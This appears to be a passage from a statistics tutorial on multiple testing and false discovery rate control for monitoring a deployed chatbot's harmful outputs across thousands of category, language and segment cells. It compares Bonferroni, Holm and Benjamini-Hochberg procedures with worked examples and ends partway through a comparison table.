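# Multiple testing and false discovery control when monitoring AI systems across many failure categories and user segments

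## How checking thousands of categories and segments produces false alarms

Multiple testing, or the multiple comparisons problem, is the build-up of chance findings from running many statistical tests at once. Each test has a small probability of showing an effect that does not exist, so across thousands of tests, some false alarms are close to certain. The problem drew wide attention among statisticians in the 1950s and grew much larger once genetics laboratories could test tens of thousands of genes in a single experiment.

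Companies run into the multiple testing problem when they monitor their AI systems after release. A company with a chatbot wants to know whether harmful answers have become more frequent, and it wants the figures broken down by kind of harm, language, product and type of customer, because a global average can hide a failure confined to one language. Each breakdown adds tests, and more tests produce more false alarms by chance. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but that makes it easier to miss a real failure in a small group.

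### One cell, tested once

In an invented example, users on the free plan hold 20,000 conversations a week in Portuguese in a company's mobile app, and an automated screen checks each one for dangerous medical advice. We call this combination of harm category, language, product and customer segment a cell. Over past months the screen has flagged 1 in 10,000 of the cell's conversations, which is its baseline rate, so an ordinary week has two failures on average. We assume for now that the company knows the baseline exactly and the screen makes no mistakes.

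This week the screen flags six failures, three times the usual number, but small counts vary a lot by chance, so the system may not have changed. A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis that the cell's failure rate has not risen above its baseline. If that is true and failures occur independently of one another, the weekly count very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, with a mean of 2. The probability of exactly k failures is then e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!. Summing this from k = 6 upwards gives a probability of 0.017 for six or more failures.

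This number is the p-value, the probability of seeing data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. In the tutorial *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?*, a p-value of 0.02 describes a result that should occur 2 times in 100 when the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as a 2% probability that nothing has changed. That probability also depends on how often real failures occur, and the p-value is calculated without that information.

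The company fixes a significance level in advance and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is at or below it. The usual level is 0.05, which Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018) call completely arbitrary in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* At this level, the company raises an alarm for this cell at six or more failures, because five failures have a p-value of 0.053.

The decision can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm (Type I error) is an alarm for a cell whose failure rate has not risen. In the Portuguese cell, this happens in 1.7% of unchanged weeks. A missed failure (Type II error) is the absence of an alarm when the rate has risen. Suppose a software update triples the Portuguese cell's rate to 3 in 10,000. The expected count is then six failures a week, but the actual count will reach the alarm threshold of six in only 55% of weeks. That 55% is the test's power against a tripling,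 which is the probability that it detects a rise of that size. Its power is 21% against a doubling and 93% against a fivefold rise. So even when only one cell is monitored, a test on one week's data will often miss a rise that any safety team would want to know about.

### Monitoring as hypothesis testing

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that people should monitor deployed models in general this way. They work in clinical AI and cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing checks as manual, sporadic and reactive. Many of these checks measure average performance, which can mask a decline in one group of patients.

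The proposed test compares a sample from before deployment with a sample from after. M₀ is the model's performance before deployment, M₁ is its performance after, and τ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate. The null hypothesis is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, and the alternative is M₀ − M₁ > τ. The hospital computes a test statistic from the two samples and rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic exceeds a critical value. A variant tests whether current performance has fallen below a fixed minimum, without comparing it with past performance.

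The Portuguese cell fits the pattern, with a failure rate in place of performance, a known baseline in place of the earlier sample, and τ set to zero. If the company chose a larger τ to tolerate a doubling of the rate, the test would have to allow for four expected failures instead of two, and the alarm threshold would rise from six failures to nine. A cell still at its baseline would then raise an alarm in only 0.02% of weeks, but a cell whose rate had tripled would raise one in only 15% of weeks.

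This framing gives the hospital an error rate that is stated in advance and that a regulator can check. Dolin and colleagues compare it with three alternatives. Models that keep learning from incoming data need frequent correct labels and leave auditors no fixed version to examine. Bayesian change-point detection, which keeps a running probability that the data have shifted, depends on prior probabilities that clinics rarely have, and it shows when a change happened but not where. Conformal methods make few assumptions about the shape of the data, but they still require that the order of the data carry no information, which tends not to be true of hospital data. These objections are reasonable, but Dolin and colleagues support their case with argument rather than a head-to-head trial.

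Two gaps in the proposal matter more for a company with a chatbot. It covers only predictive models, not generative ones. Its guarantee also applies to only one comparison at a time. The paper includes little more than a sentence recommending multiple testing methods for when many monitors run together across features, subgroups and metrics.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) applies this framing to language models. The operator scores each completed interaction, and the scores may feed into an error rate for a particular subgroup. The operator raises an alarm the first time a statistic computed from the scores passes a bound chosen to control false alarms under normal behaviour. Xie cautions that conversations with a deployed model are not independent, because users adapt to earlier answers, retrieval sources change and tools create feedback loops.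 The p-value from the Poisson calculation above assumes independence, so it may be unreliable.

Much monitoring doesn't use p-values. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found that the most prominent detection techniques are fixed thresholds, distances between data distributions, hand-written rules and language models acting as judges. Hypothesis tests also appear, and subgroup-level detection gets less attention. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, only nine evaluate it in live production.

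Fixed thresholds also produce false alarms. In the Portuguese cell, a rule such as "alert when the failure rate reaches three times its baseline" triggers at six failures, so it has the same 1.7% false alarm probability. That probability depends on the amount of traffic. In a cell with one tenth the traffic, a single failure would trigger the alert, and at least one failure occurs in 18% of ordinary weeks.

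In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran a small simulation of 30 days of monitoring on a standard income data set. Singh drew each day's batch from the reference data, so every alarm was false. The population stability index, a common industry measure of distribution change, raised an alarm at its usual threshold on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. The simulation used only five random seeds, but false alarms on all 30 days are too large an effect to attribute to that. It is a weak source in other respects. According to the text, a correction for multiple testing greatly reduced false alarms, but the counts in the tables are identical with and without it.

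### The grid: 20,000 cells

Monitoring the whole service means watching many such cells. The hypothetical company handles ten million conversations a week in 25 languages, through 5 products, for 4 customer segments, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 slices of traffic. If traffic is divided equally, each slice has 20,000 conversations a week. (Real traffic is very uneven, and cells with few conversations raise difficulties of their own.) The company screens every conversation for 40 categories of harm, so the grid has 500 × 40 = 20,000 cells. Like the Portuguese cell, each has 20,000 conversations a week and a baseline failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so two failures are expected each week.

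The screen flags about 40,000 failures a week across the grid even when nothing is wrong. Nobody can read them all closely, so the company would want to test each cell to decide where to look.

Suppose no failure rate has risen. A single test at the 0.05 level then has a 0.95 probability of raising no false alarm. If the tests are independent, the probability that 20 of them raise none is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. For 100 tests it is 99.4%. Jafari and Ansari-Pour calculate the same two figures for geneticists, who test 20,000 genes on one microarray, the same as the number of cells here.

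Even when tests are not independent, the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the tests' individual chances. *Etymologia* (2015), a short note on the history of the Bonferroni correction, gives the example of five comparisons at 0.05, where the risk is at most 25%. If the five tests are independent, the risk is about 23%. This upper bound is useful for a handful of tests but not for 20,000, because the sum is then far above 100%.

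A week without false alarms is practically impossible on the grid, so the expected number of false alarms is more informative than the chance of having any. It is also simpler to compute. Running 20,000 tests at a level of 0.05 gives an average of up to 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 false alarms a week, and a level of 0.001 gives up to 20. These averages hold whether or not the tests are independent, because expected values always add. Dependence changes how the alarms cluster, so that some weeks have far more than the average and others far fewer.

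### Why exact tests give fewer

The words "up to" are needed because failures come in whole numbers, and no count in a cell has a p-value of exactly 0.05. An alarm at five failures would have a false alarm probability of 5.3%, slightly above the permitted level, so the threshold must be six, where the probability is 1.7%. The grid therefore produces about 331 false alarms a week at the 0.05 level, a third of the nominal 1,000. At the 0.001 level, the threshold is nine failures and the expected number of false alarms is about 5 instead of 20. In cells with more expected failures, successive p-values are closer together, so the false alarm rate is closer to the nominal level.

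| Alarm when a cell has at least | False alarm probability in one cell | Expected false alarms among 20,000 unchanged cells | Power if the rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 failures | 14.3% | 2,858 | 85% |
| 5 failures | 5.3% | 1,053 | 71% |
| 6 failures | 1.7% | 331 | 55% |
| 7 failures | 0.45% | 91 | 39% |
| 8 failures | 0.11% | 22 | 26% |
| 9 failures | 0.024% | 5 | 15% |
| 10 failures | 0.005% | 1 | 8% |

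The ten failures in the bottom row are five times what a cell normally has, yet about one unchanged cell a week will reach ten by chance alone. An engineer who saw only that cell on a dashboard would have good reason to be alarmed, but much less reason after learning that it was the highest of 20,000.

The small reduction in false alarms depends on computing the p-values exactly. Many monitoring tools instead approximate them with the normal distribution (the bell curve). For counts of right and wrong answers, Dolin and colleagues say this approximation usually requires at least five expected cases of each kind. A cell with two expected failures does not meet that condition. If the company used the approximation anyway at a nominal level of 0.001, seven or more failures would trigger an alarm, and the grid would produce about 91 false alarms a week instead of the planned maximum of 20.

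### How the grid grows

The number of tests is the product of the grid's dimensions, so adding one value to any dimension adds a test for every combination of the others. A twenty-sixth language adds 5 products × 4 segments × 40 harms, or 800 tests, and up to 40 more false alarms a week at the 0.05 level. A sixth product adds 4,000 tests and up to 200 false alarms, and a fifth customer segment adds 5,000 tests and up to 250. Separating text from voice conversations in every cell doubles the total to 40,000 tests and up to 2,000 false alarms a week.

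Each of these decisions is sensible on its own. A product manager who asks for a separate figure for one more customer group wants to see failures that the current grid lumps together, and is probably not thinking about the 5,000 tests. Splitting existing traffic also leaves fewer conversations in each new cell, which reduces the power of its test.

### What a reviewer faces

Suppose a week produces 1,000 alarms at the 0.05 level, and three of them are real. An alarm picked at random from that week has a 0.3% chance of being real, even though each has a p-value below 0.05, which many readers would take to mean that the alarm is at least 95% likely to be right. The test still flags only about 5% of unchanged cells, as designed, but there are so many of these cells that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

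Reviewing one week's alarms at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, more than four working weeks for one person, and a new set arrives the next week. If the reviewer has time for only 50 alarms and picks them at random, there is an 86% chance that none of the three real ones is among them. The reviewer can't detect the three real alarms from the weekly total either, because with independent tests the number of false alarms varies by about 31 in either direction from week to week. Exact tests reduce the number of false alarms to roughly 331, but the three real ones would still make up less than 1% of the total.

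Reading the flagged conversations may not show whether an alarm is false. An alarm is false if the cell's failure rate has not risen. The six Portuguese conversations behind a false alarm still contain dangerous medical advice, and each may deserve its own response. The reviewer has to determine whether the six failures share a cause, such as a faulty update, or are unrelated and happened to fall in the same week. That usually takes more data or a closer look at the system, and therefore more than ten minutes.

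A team in this position may begin to ignore its monitoring signals or switch them off. Singh warns of this alarm fatigue but did not measure it, because the simulation included no engineers. The company can instead require stronger evidence, either by choosing a lower significance level itself or by using a formal correction such as Bonferroni's. At 0.001, the exact tests produce about 5 false alarms a week, which one person can investigate properly. But an alarm now requires nine failures, so if the update has tripled the rate of dangerous medical advice in Portuguese, the company has a 15% chance of detecting it that week.

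## Which error to control, and over which set of tests

Whether a threshold of nine failures is a good trade-off depends on what people do with the alarms. Statisticians have defined several error rates for different uses. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) starts from a table that sorts tests by whether the null hypothesis is true and whether the test rejected it.

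Suppose the failure rate has tripled in 100 of the grid's 20,000 cells and has stayed at its baseline in the others. With the threshold at nine failures, an average week looks like this:

| | No alarm | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate has not risen (true null hypothesis) | U = 19,895 | V = 5 | m₀ = 19,900 |
| Rate has risen (false null hypothesis) | T = 85 | S = 15 | m − m₀ = 100 |
| Total | m − R = 19,980 | R = 20 | m = 20,000 |

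The company sees only the bottom row. It knows that it has 20 alarms, but not that five of them are false or that 85 failing cells raised none. Five error rates follow from the table, where P stands for probability and E for expected value:

- The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, the share of false alarms among one week's alarms. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, set it to zero when there are no alarms. In the table it is 5/20, or 25%.
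- The false discovery rate (FDR) is E(FDP), the average of that share over many such weeks. Here it is about 24%.
- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is P(V ≥ 1), the probability of at least one false alarm. Here it is 99%.
- The per-family error rate (PFER) is E(V), the expected number of false alarms. Here it is 4.7.
- The false nondiscovery rate (FNR) is the expected value of T/(m − R), the share of failing cells among those that raised no alarm. Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates*, treat it as the FDR's counterpart for missed failures. Here it is 0.4%.

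The false alarm rates always satisfy FDR ≤ FWER ≤ PFER, so a company that keeps the PFER below 5% also keeps the other two below 5%. The order comes from averaging over weeks. In a week with no false alarms, V and the FDP are both zero, and in any other week, the FDP is at most 1 and V is at least 1. Andrew Frane points out that the Bonferroni correction controls the PFER, although most people use it to control the FWER.

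### What each rate tells the recipient

The next table gives the rates for other thresholds, again with 100 tripled cells and independent tests.

| Alarm at | PFER | FWER | FDR | Real rises missed | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 failures | 330 | 100% | 86% | 45% | 0.23% |
| 8 failures | 22 | 100% | 46% | 74% | 0.37% |
| 9 failures | 4.7 | 99% | 24% | 85% | 0.42% |
| 10 failures | 0.9 | 60% | 10% | 92% | 0.46% |
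| 11 failures | 0.2 | 15% | 4% | 96% | 0.48% |
| 12 failures | 0.03 | 3% | 1% | 98% | 0.49% |

If a company holds the FWER at 5%, the list will be free of false alarms in at least 95 weeks out of 100, so a reviewer can act on every alarm without much further checking. The PFER is more useful for planning staff time, because it gives the average number of investigations that will find no rise.

The FDR is an average over many weeks, so the share of false alarms in a particular week's list, called the false discovery proportion (FDP), can be much higher. With eleven failures and an FDR of 4%, about 85% of weeks have no false alarms, and in the remaining weeks about a quarter of the list is false. A reviewer who wants a guarantee about this week's list needs a limit on the FDP itself, such as a 95% probability that it stays below 10%.

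The FNR is a poor guide on this grid. It stays below 0.5% in every row, even at twelve failures, where the company misses 98% of the real rises. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have an FNR of 0.5%, because only 100 of the 20,000 cells are failing. The company has to look at power to learn how many real rises it misses.

### Weeks when nothing is wrong

When no failure rate has risen, every alarm is false. The FDP is then 1 in any week with an alarm and 0 in any week without one, so its average, the FDR, equals the probability of at least one alarm, which is the FWER. At a threshold of eleven failures, the FDR is 4% when the failure rates of 100 cells have tripled but 15% when no rate has risen. To keep the FDR below 5% in both cases, the company needs either a threshold of twelve or a procedure that adjusts the threshold to the data.

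A recipient might prefer a guarantee on the share of false alarms that covers only the weeks with alarms, since those weeks create work. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that no procedure can provide one, because in a week with no real problems, every alarm is false.

This matters most when real failures are rare. Suppose they occur in 5 weeks out of 100 and the monitor always catches them. With an FDR limit of 5%, about 5 of the 95 weeks without failures will also have alarms. About half of the weeks with alarms will then have only false alarms, even though the FDR never exceeds 5%.

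### Known failures make room for doubtful alarms

FDR control limits the expected proportion of alarms that are false, so the company can meet the limit by adding alarms that are certain to be real. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) quotes a warning from the statisticians Finner and Roters about "cheating with FDR". If an experimenter testing one doubtful hypothesis adds another that is nearly certain to be correctly rejected, a false rejection of the doubtful one makes up only half of the rejections, so the experimenter can test it at twice the stated level.

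The same thing can happen on the grid by accident. Suppose the company adds 19 cells with large failures that everyone already knows about. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the usual method of controlling the FDR, the p-value required for the weakest alarm is 0.05 × (number of alarms) / (number of cells). If there is only one alarm among 20,000 cells, it needs a p-value of 0.0000025, which takes twelve failures. With the 19 known failures on the list, a twentieth alarm needs a p-value of only 0.00005, which takes ten. The expected number of false alarms in a week with no new failures rises from 0.03 to 0.9, but the FDR is still about 4.5% because the 19 real alarms count toward the total.

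But the reviewer will skip the 19 known failures and look only for new ones. If nothing new has gone wrong, everything left on the list is a false discovery, and there is at least one in about 60% of weeks. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes this kind of cheating, in which the researcher shrinks the list after the test. It proposes a method that gives the researcher a collection of permitted lists. The researcher can choose any of them after seeing the data, and the FDR guarantee still holds. More simply, the company could remove known failures from the family before testing and track them separately.

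### The chance that one alarm is false

The FDR is the chance that an alarm picked at random from the list is false, as Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) explain in *The edge of discovery*. Alarms close to the threshold are more likely to be false than that, so an FDR of 5% does not mean that each alarm has a 5% chance of being false. Soloff and colleagues repeated simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's paper and found settings where the FDR was at most 5%, yet the alarm with the largest p-value was false more than 30% of the time.

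The grid has the same gap. With 100 tripled cells and a threshold of nine, 24% of alarms are false on average. The figure is 36% among cells with exactly nine failures and about 1% among those with twelve or more. A reviewer who applied the average to every alarm would trust the weakest ones too much and the strongest too little. The reviewer could instead use the local false discovery rate, the probability that one particular cell's alarm is false, but this requires a model of all the cells.

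Soloff and colleagues also caution against setting the FDR limit at the point where following up alarms stops being worthwhile. If a false alarm costs the company as much as nine real ones gain it, a list with an FDR of 10% is worth no more on average than an empty list. The company would do better to drop the weakest alarms and keep the rest.

### Choosing the family

All of these rates apply to a family of tests, and the mathematics does not determine which tests belong together. The company could treat the whole grid as one family, or give each of its five products a family of 4,000 cells. It could also assign each of the 40 categories of harm to a separate team with its own family of 500 cells.

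Suppose the Portuguese cell has ten failures of dangerous medical advice this week, which gives a p-value of 0.0000465. The Bonferroni correction compares this with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, so the same result can raise an alarm in one family of tests and not in another. In the medical advice team's family of 500, the limit is 0.0001 and the cell raises an alarm. In the product's family of 4,000, the limit is 0.0000125 and it does not. Over the whole grid, the limit is 0.0000025, and the p-value is almost 20 times that.

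| Family | Cells in each family | Failures needed for an alarm | Power if the rate has tripled | Chance of a false alarm somewhere on the quiet grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 20,000 | 12 | 2% | 3% |
| One per product | 4,000 | 11 | 4% | 15% |
| One per harm team | 500 | 10 | 8% | about 60% |

Researchers face the same choice in published work. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment on making rules in which one test has a p-value of 0.009. After the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's, the p-value is 0.017 in a family of two tests on related outcomes. With all ten tests in one family, it is 0.077, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper argues for grouping tests by what they measure, but it reports both results so readers can see how the choice of family changes the p-value.

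*Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) shows how awkward it can be to choose which tests to correct for. In a study of a cancer drug, the best of ten patient measurements has a p-value of 0.007, which a Bonferroni correction raises to 0.07. Suppose another research group works only on that measurement and asks for the data. That group has run a single test, so it can claim a significant result from the same patients. But if the original researchers had contacted the group because the result looked good, the correction would seem necessary again. Geneticists are also inconsistent, since they correct for a million genetic variants when they study one trait but usually do not correct for the number of traits.

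Clinical trials require researchers to declare their main hypothesis in advance. A monitoring company can similarly write down its families, the sets of tests it will correct together, before the data arrive. Otherwise, a team with a borderline alarm could choose a smaller family in which the alarm is statistically significant.

The size of the family should depend on who receives the alarms. A medical advice team that reads only its own list can reasonably use its 500 cells as the family, and it will see a false alarm in about 2% of quiet weeks. A head of safety who reads all 40 lists will see at least one false alarm in about 60% of quiet weeks. If one person is responsible for the combined list, the company should also check that list's error rate.

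### Splitting and pooling under the FDR

Splitting a set of tests into separate analyses affects the FDR less than the FWER. Efron (2008) notes in *Simultaneous inference* that dividing a Bonferroni analysis into two halves effectively doubles the permitted error, because each half divides 0.05 by half as many tests. But if 10% of the alarms in each half are false, 10% of the combined alarms are false too.

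Pooling tests from different groups can distort the results for each group. Efron analyzed brain scans comparing six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 points. A single analysis with an FDR limit of 10% found 198 significant points, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses of the two halves found 281 in the front and none in the back. In the pooled analysis, strong signals at the front had loosened the threshold for the back, and the many unremarkable points at the back had tightened it for the front. Pooling a product that has many real failures with a stable one could loosen the stable product's alarm threshold in the same way.

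Efron adds that splitting is safe only if each family can expect a reasonable number of alarms. Small families on the grid do not meet this condition when failures are rare. If each of the 40 teams held its FDR at exactly 5% in a quiet week, each would have a 5% chance of a false alarm. The combined list would have an 87% chance of containing at least one, so its FDR would be 87%. Most teams would raise no alarm, but their empty lists would not reduce the share of false alarms on the combined list.

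### How Optimizely groups its tests

Optimizely, which sells software for comparing versions of a website or product, has made these decisions for its customers. Its documentation gives an example with ten comparisons and two apparent winners, one of which is false. Only one comparison in ten is wrong, but a customer who adopts one of the two winners has a 50% chance of picking the false one. Optimizely calls this 50% a false discovery rate, though strictly it is the false discovery proportion of a single experiment.

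The software sorts a customer's metrics into tiers and applies a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It evaluates the primary metric separately, so adding other metrics does not delay its result. The metrics ranked second to fifth are secondary, and their thresholds depend on how many metrics and versions the customer compares. The rest are monitoring metrics, and each has a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of monitoring metrics.

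Optimizely warns that its FDR control "is not maintained" once a customer breaks the results down by segment. Each further breakdown raises the risk of false positives, so it advises customers to use segments for exploration and not for decisions. That advice suits a shop testing a new checkout page, which mainly needs to know which version works better overall. A company looking for a failure in one language cannot follow it, because it needs to make decisions about segments. It therefore has to count every segment it checks as a test in the family.

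Tiers could still help such a company, for example by putting a few of the most serious harms in their own family. But copying Optimizely's weights directly would work badly. If each of the grid's 20,000 cells were a metric, five would be in the top tiers, and each of the other 19,995, almost certainly including those for a small language, would have a weight of 1/19,995.

### Whether to correct at all

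Some statisticians and epidemiologists reject these corrections altogether. Rothman's (1990) argument in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* starts from the fact that a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, however many other tests the researcher runs. Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* that the FWER matters only for a joint claim, such as "at least one of these cells has risen", and that a claim about a single cell rests on that cell's own test and needs no correction. In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), he also argues that error control for each reported hypothesis makes control over the larger set irrelevant.

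Rothman and Rubin are right about the individual test, but a reviewer can't use its error rate to judge what share of the alarms are real. The reviewer sees only the cells that raised alarms, which the company selected because their p-values were small. On a quiet grid with a threshold of six failures, each test has only a 1.7% chance of a false alarm, yet all of the roughly 331 alarms are false.

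Rothman also claims that corrections assume a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance explains everything in the data. He thinks this assumption undermines empirical research, which looks for regular causes. Frane replies that the Bonferroni correction does not need it. If only m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, the chance of any false alarm is at most m₀ × 0.05/m, which is never more than 0.05, no matter how many real failures there are. The assumption is also nearly true of the grid in most weeks, since few cells change from one week to the next.

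Rothman also argues that scientists should follow up surprising findings even if some turn out to be wrong, because a strict correction makes them miss important ones. This is persuasive where leads are scarce and checking them takes little effort. Pawitan and Sjölander contrast this view with the experience of genetics, where researchers spent about two decades on candidate genes for complex diseases and could replicate few of their findings. The field then adopted a very strict threshold with little opposition. A company with hundreds of alarms a week is closer to the geneticists' position. Savitz and Olshan (1998), in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, defend a narrower claim that the company can accept. Under it, a dashboard can show uncorrected failure rates as a description, as long as nobody treats each high figure as an alarm.

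Perneger argues in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* that the meaning of a finding should not depend on how many other tests someone ran. Pawitan and Sjölander trace this difficulty to two uses of the p-value. It needs no correction when it measures the evidence in one set of data, but it does when it is used to judge how often a decision rule will go wrong over many repetitions. In a scientific study those repetitions are usually imaginary, so it is hard to say what they should include. But a monitoring system repeats the same tests every week, so the company can count the errors over time.

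Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009; journal version 2012), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object to the null hypothesis itself. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they see little point in guarding against falsely rejecting that claim. The null hypothesis on the grid is easier to believe, because it also covers rates that have fallen. Even if the objection holds, the reviewer could still get too many alarms. Suppose the expected failures in every cell rose by 5%, from 2 to 2.1. Every null hypothesis would be false, so no alarm would be a false alarm, but a threshold of six would produce about 409 alarms a week, hardly any of them worth investigating. A tolerance like the one Dolin and colleagues propose would deal with this better than dropping the correction.

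Gelman and colleagues worry more about getting the direction or size of an effect wrong. They are right that strict thresholds lead to exaggerated estimates. If a cell's failure rate has doubled and the threshold is nine failures, the cell triggers an alarm only when its count is at least 4.5 times the baseline. Every such alarm overstates the increase, and a stricter threshold would overstate it more.

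Their alternative is a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and pulls uncertain estimates towards the others. In their example, a programme for premature infants at eight sites, uncorrected tests found an effect at seven sites, FDR control at six and the Bonferroni correction at five. The model avoids a separate correction, but they acknowledge that more then depends on the modelling. In *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), Gelman likewise assumes that the prior distribution and the model of the data are correct. In an earlier post, *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper* (2014), he admitted that he now spent much of his time worrying about multiple comparisons. The 2009 paper accepts that FDR methods may make sense in genetics, where there are thousands of tests and many effects are near zero. The grid looks much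 more like the genetics case than the eight-site programme.

A more limited objection is that some correction is needed, but controlling the FWER is too strict for screening. Shalizi (2024), in *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons*, calls the probability of any error at all "a really extreme notion of error". His example is a brain scan with about 16,000 tests, where one or two false detections would do little harm. Benjamini and Hochberg make the same point about screening chemicals for new drugs, where researchers want as many candidates as possible without overwhelming the next stage of testing with false leads.

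This objection also applies to the grid. If the company keeps the FWER below 5%, it has a 2% chance of detecting a tripled rate in a given week, compared with 15% if it accepts five false alarms. The reviewer can handle five, so the stricter limit gives up power for little benefit. Benjamini and Hochberg reserve FWER control for cases where a single error is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. That would apply if any alarm automatically withdrew the chatbot from a country, but not if a reviewer only uses the alarms to decide which conversations to read first.

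## Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg step by step

The Bonferroni correction and Holm's procedure limit the chance of at least one false alarm (the FWER). The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) limits the expected share of alarms that are false (the FDR). All three use the same list of p-values and differ only in how small a p-value must be to raise an alarm, so a short list is enough to compare them by hand.

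Suppose a company watches only ten cells, and this week's tests give the following p-values, sorted from smallest to largest:

0.0002, 0.004, 0.016, 0.019, 0.024, 0.041, 0.12, 0.35, 0.6, 0.9

Six cells raise an alarm at the uncorrected 0.05 level. If no failure rate had changed, ten independent tests would produce six or more alarms in only about 3 weeks out of a million. Some of these rates have therefore almost certainly risen, but the company still has to decide which of the six alarms to trust.

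### Bonferroni

With the Bonferroni correction, the company divides the level α by the number of tests m and raises an alarm for every p-value at or below α/m. Here the threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005, which leaves two alarms, at 0.0002 and 0.004.

The proof is one line long and rests on the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the tests' individual chances. If m₀ of the cells are unchanged, each has a probability of at most α/m of raising an alarm, so

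FWER ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and to this proof holding however the tests depend on one another. The bound is loose when many failure rates have really risen. If four of the ten had risen, the chance of a false alarm would be at most 6 × 0.005, or 3%, so the method would be stricter than the company asked for.

If the tests are independent, the company can use the Šidák correction, which has a slightly higher threshold of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). For ten tests, the threshold is 0.00512. On the grid of 20,000 cells, it is less than 3% above Bonferroni's, and it still takes twelve failures to trigger an alarm.

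A larger relaxation is to limit the chance of k or more false alarms, where k depends on how many the company can tolerate. Hemerik proves that a threshold of kα/m keeps this chance at or below α. The expected number of false alarms is then at most kα, and a count that averages at most kα has a probability of at most α of reaching k. On the grid, this guarantee is too cautious to be useful. A threshold of nine failures corresponds to a p-value of 0.000237, about 95 times Bonferroni's threshold, so it guarantees only that there will be fewer than 95 false alarms in at least 95% of weeks. If the cells are independent, even ten false alarms would occur in only about 2% of weeks. Hemerik adds that such a guarantee doesn't ensure that most alarms on a short list are real. If k is 4 and there are five alarms, for example, three of them could be false.

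### Holm

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni by relaxing the threshold after every alarm:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with α/m. If it is larger, stop without raising any alarm.
2. Otherwise raise an alarm for that cell and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after that with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That cell and all those with larger p-values raise no alarm.

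Of the ten p-values, Holm's procedure raises an alarm for the smallest, 0.0002, which is below 0.05/10 = 0.005, and for the second, 0.004, which is below 0.05/9 ≈ 0.0056. It stops at the third, 0.016, which is above 0.05/8 = 0.00625, so it raises the same two alarms as Bonferroni. If the second p-value had been 0.0053, Holm's procedure would still have raised an alarm for it, but Bonferroni's would not have.

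The idea is that once one cell has raised an alarm, only m − 1 cells are left that could raise a false one. The proof does not assume that the first alarm is real. By the union bound, the probability that all m₀ unchanged cells have p-values above α/m₀ is at least 1 − α. Suppose this happens in a given week, and consider the first unchanged cell the procedure reaches. Every earlier alarm is real, and there are only m − m₀ real rises, so at least m₀ cells remain, including this one. The current threshold is therefore at most α/m₀. The cell's p-value is above that, so the procedure stops before it raises a false alarm.

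Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's, under the same conditions, and never raises fewer alarms. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call it uniformly better, but note that Bonferroni was still the most widely recommended method in public health. They suggest that researchers may have neglected Holm's procedure because it was framed in terms of rejecting hypotheses rather than p-values.

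They therefore recommend adjusted p-values, which a dashboard can show next to each cell. For Bonferroni, the company multiplies every p-value by m. For Holm, it multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next smallest by m − 1 and so on, raising any result that is lower than the one before it to match. A cell triggers an alarm if its adjusted p-value is 0.05 or less. In the example, the first three Holm-adjusted values are 0.002, 0.036 and 0.128.

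### Benjamini-Hochberg

BH also sorts the p-values, but its thresholds rise much faster, and it looks for the last p-value that passes instead of stopping at the first that fails:

1. Compare the p-value in position i with i × α/m.
2. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
3. Raise an alarm for that cell and for every cell with a smaller p-value.

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | BH threshold | Alarm from |
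|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | all three |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | all three |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | BH |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | BH |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | BH |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | none |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | none |
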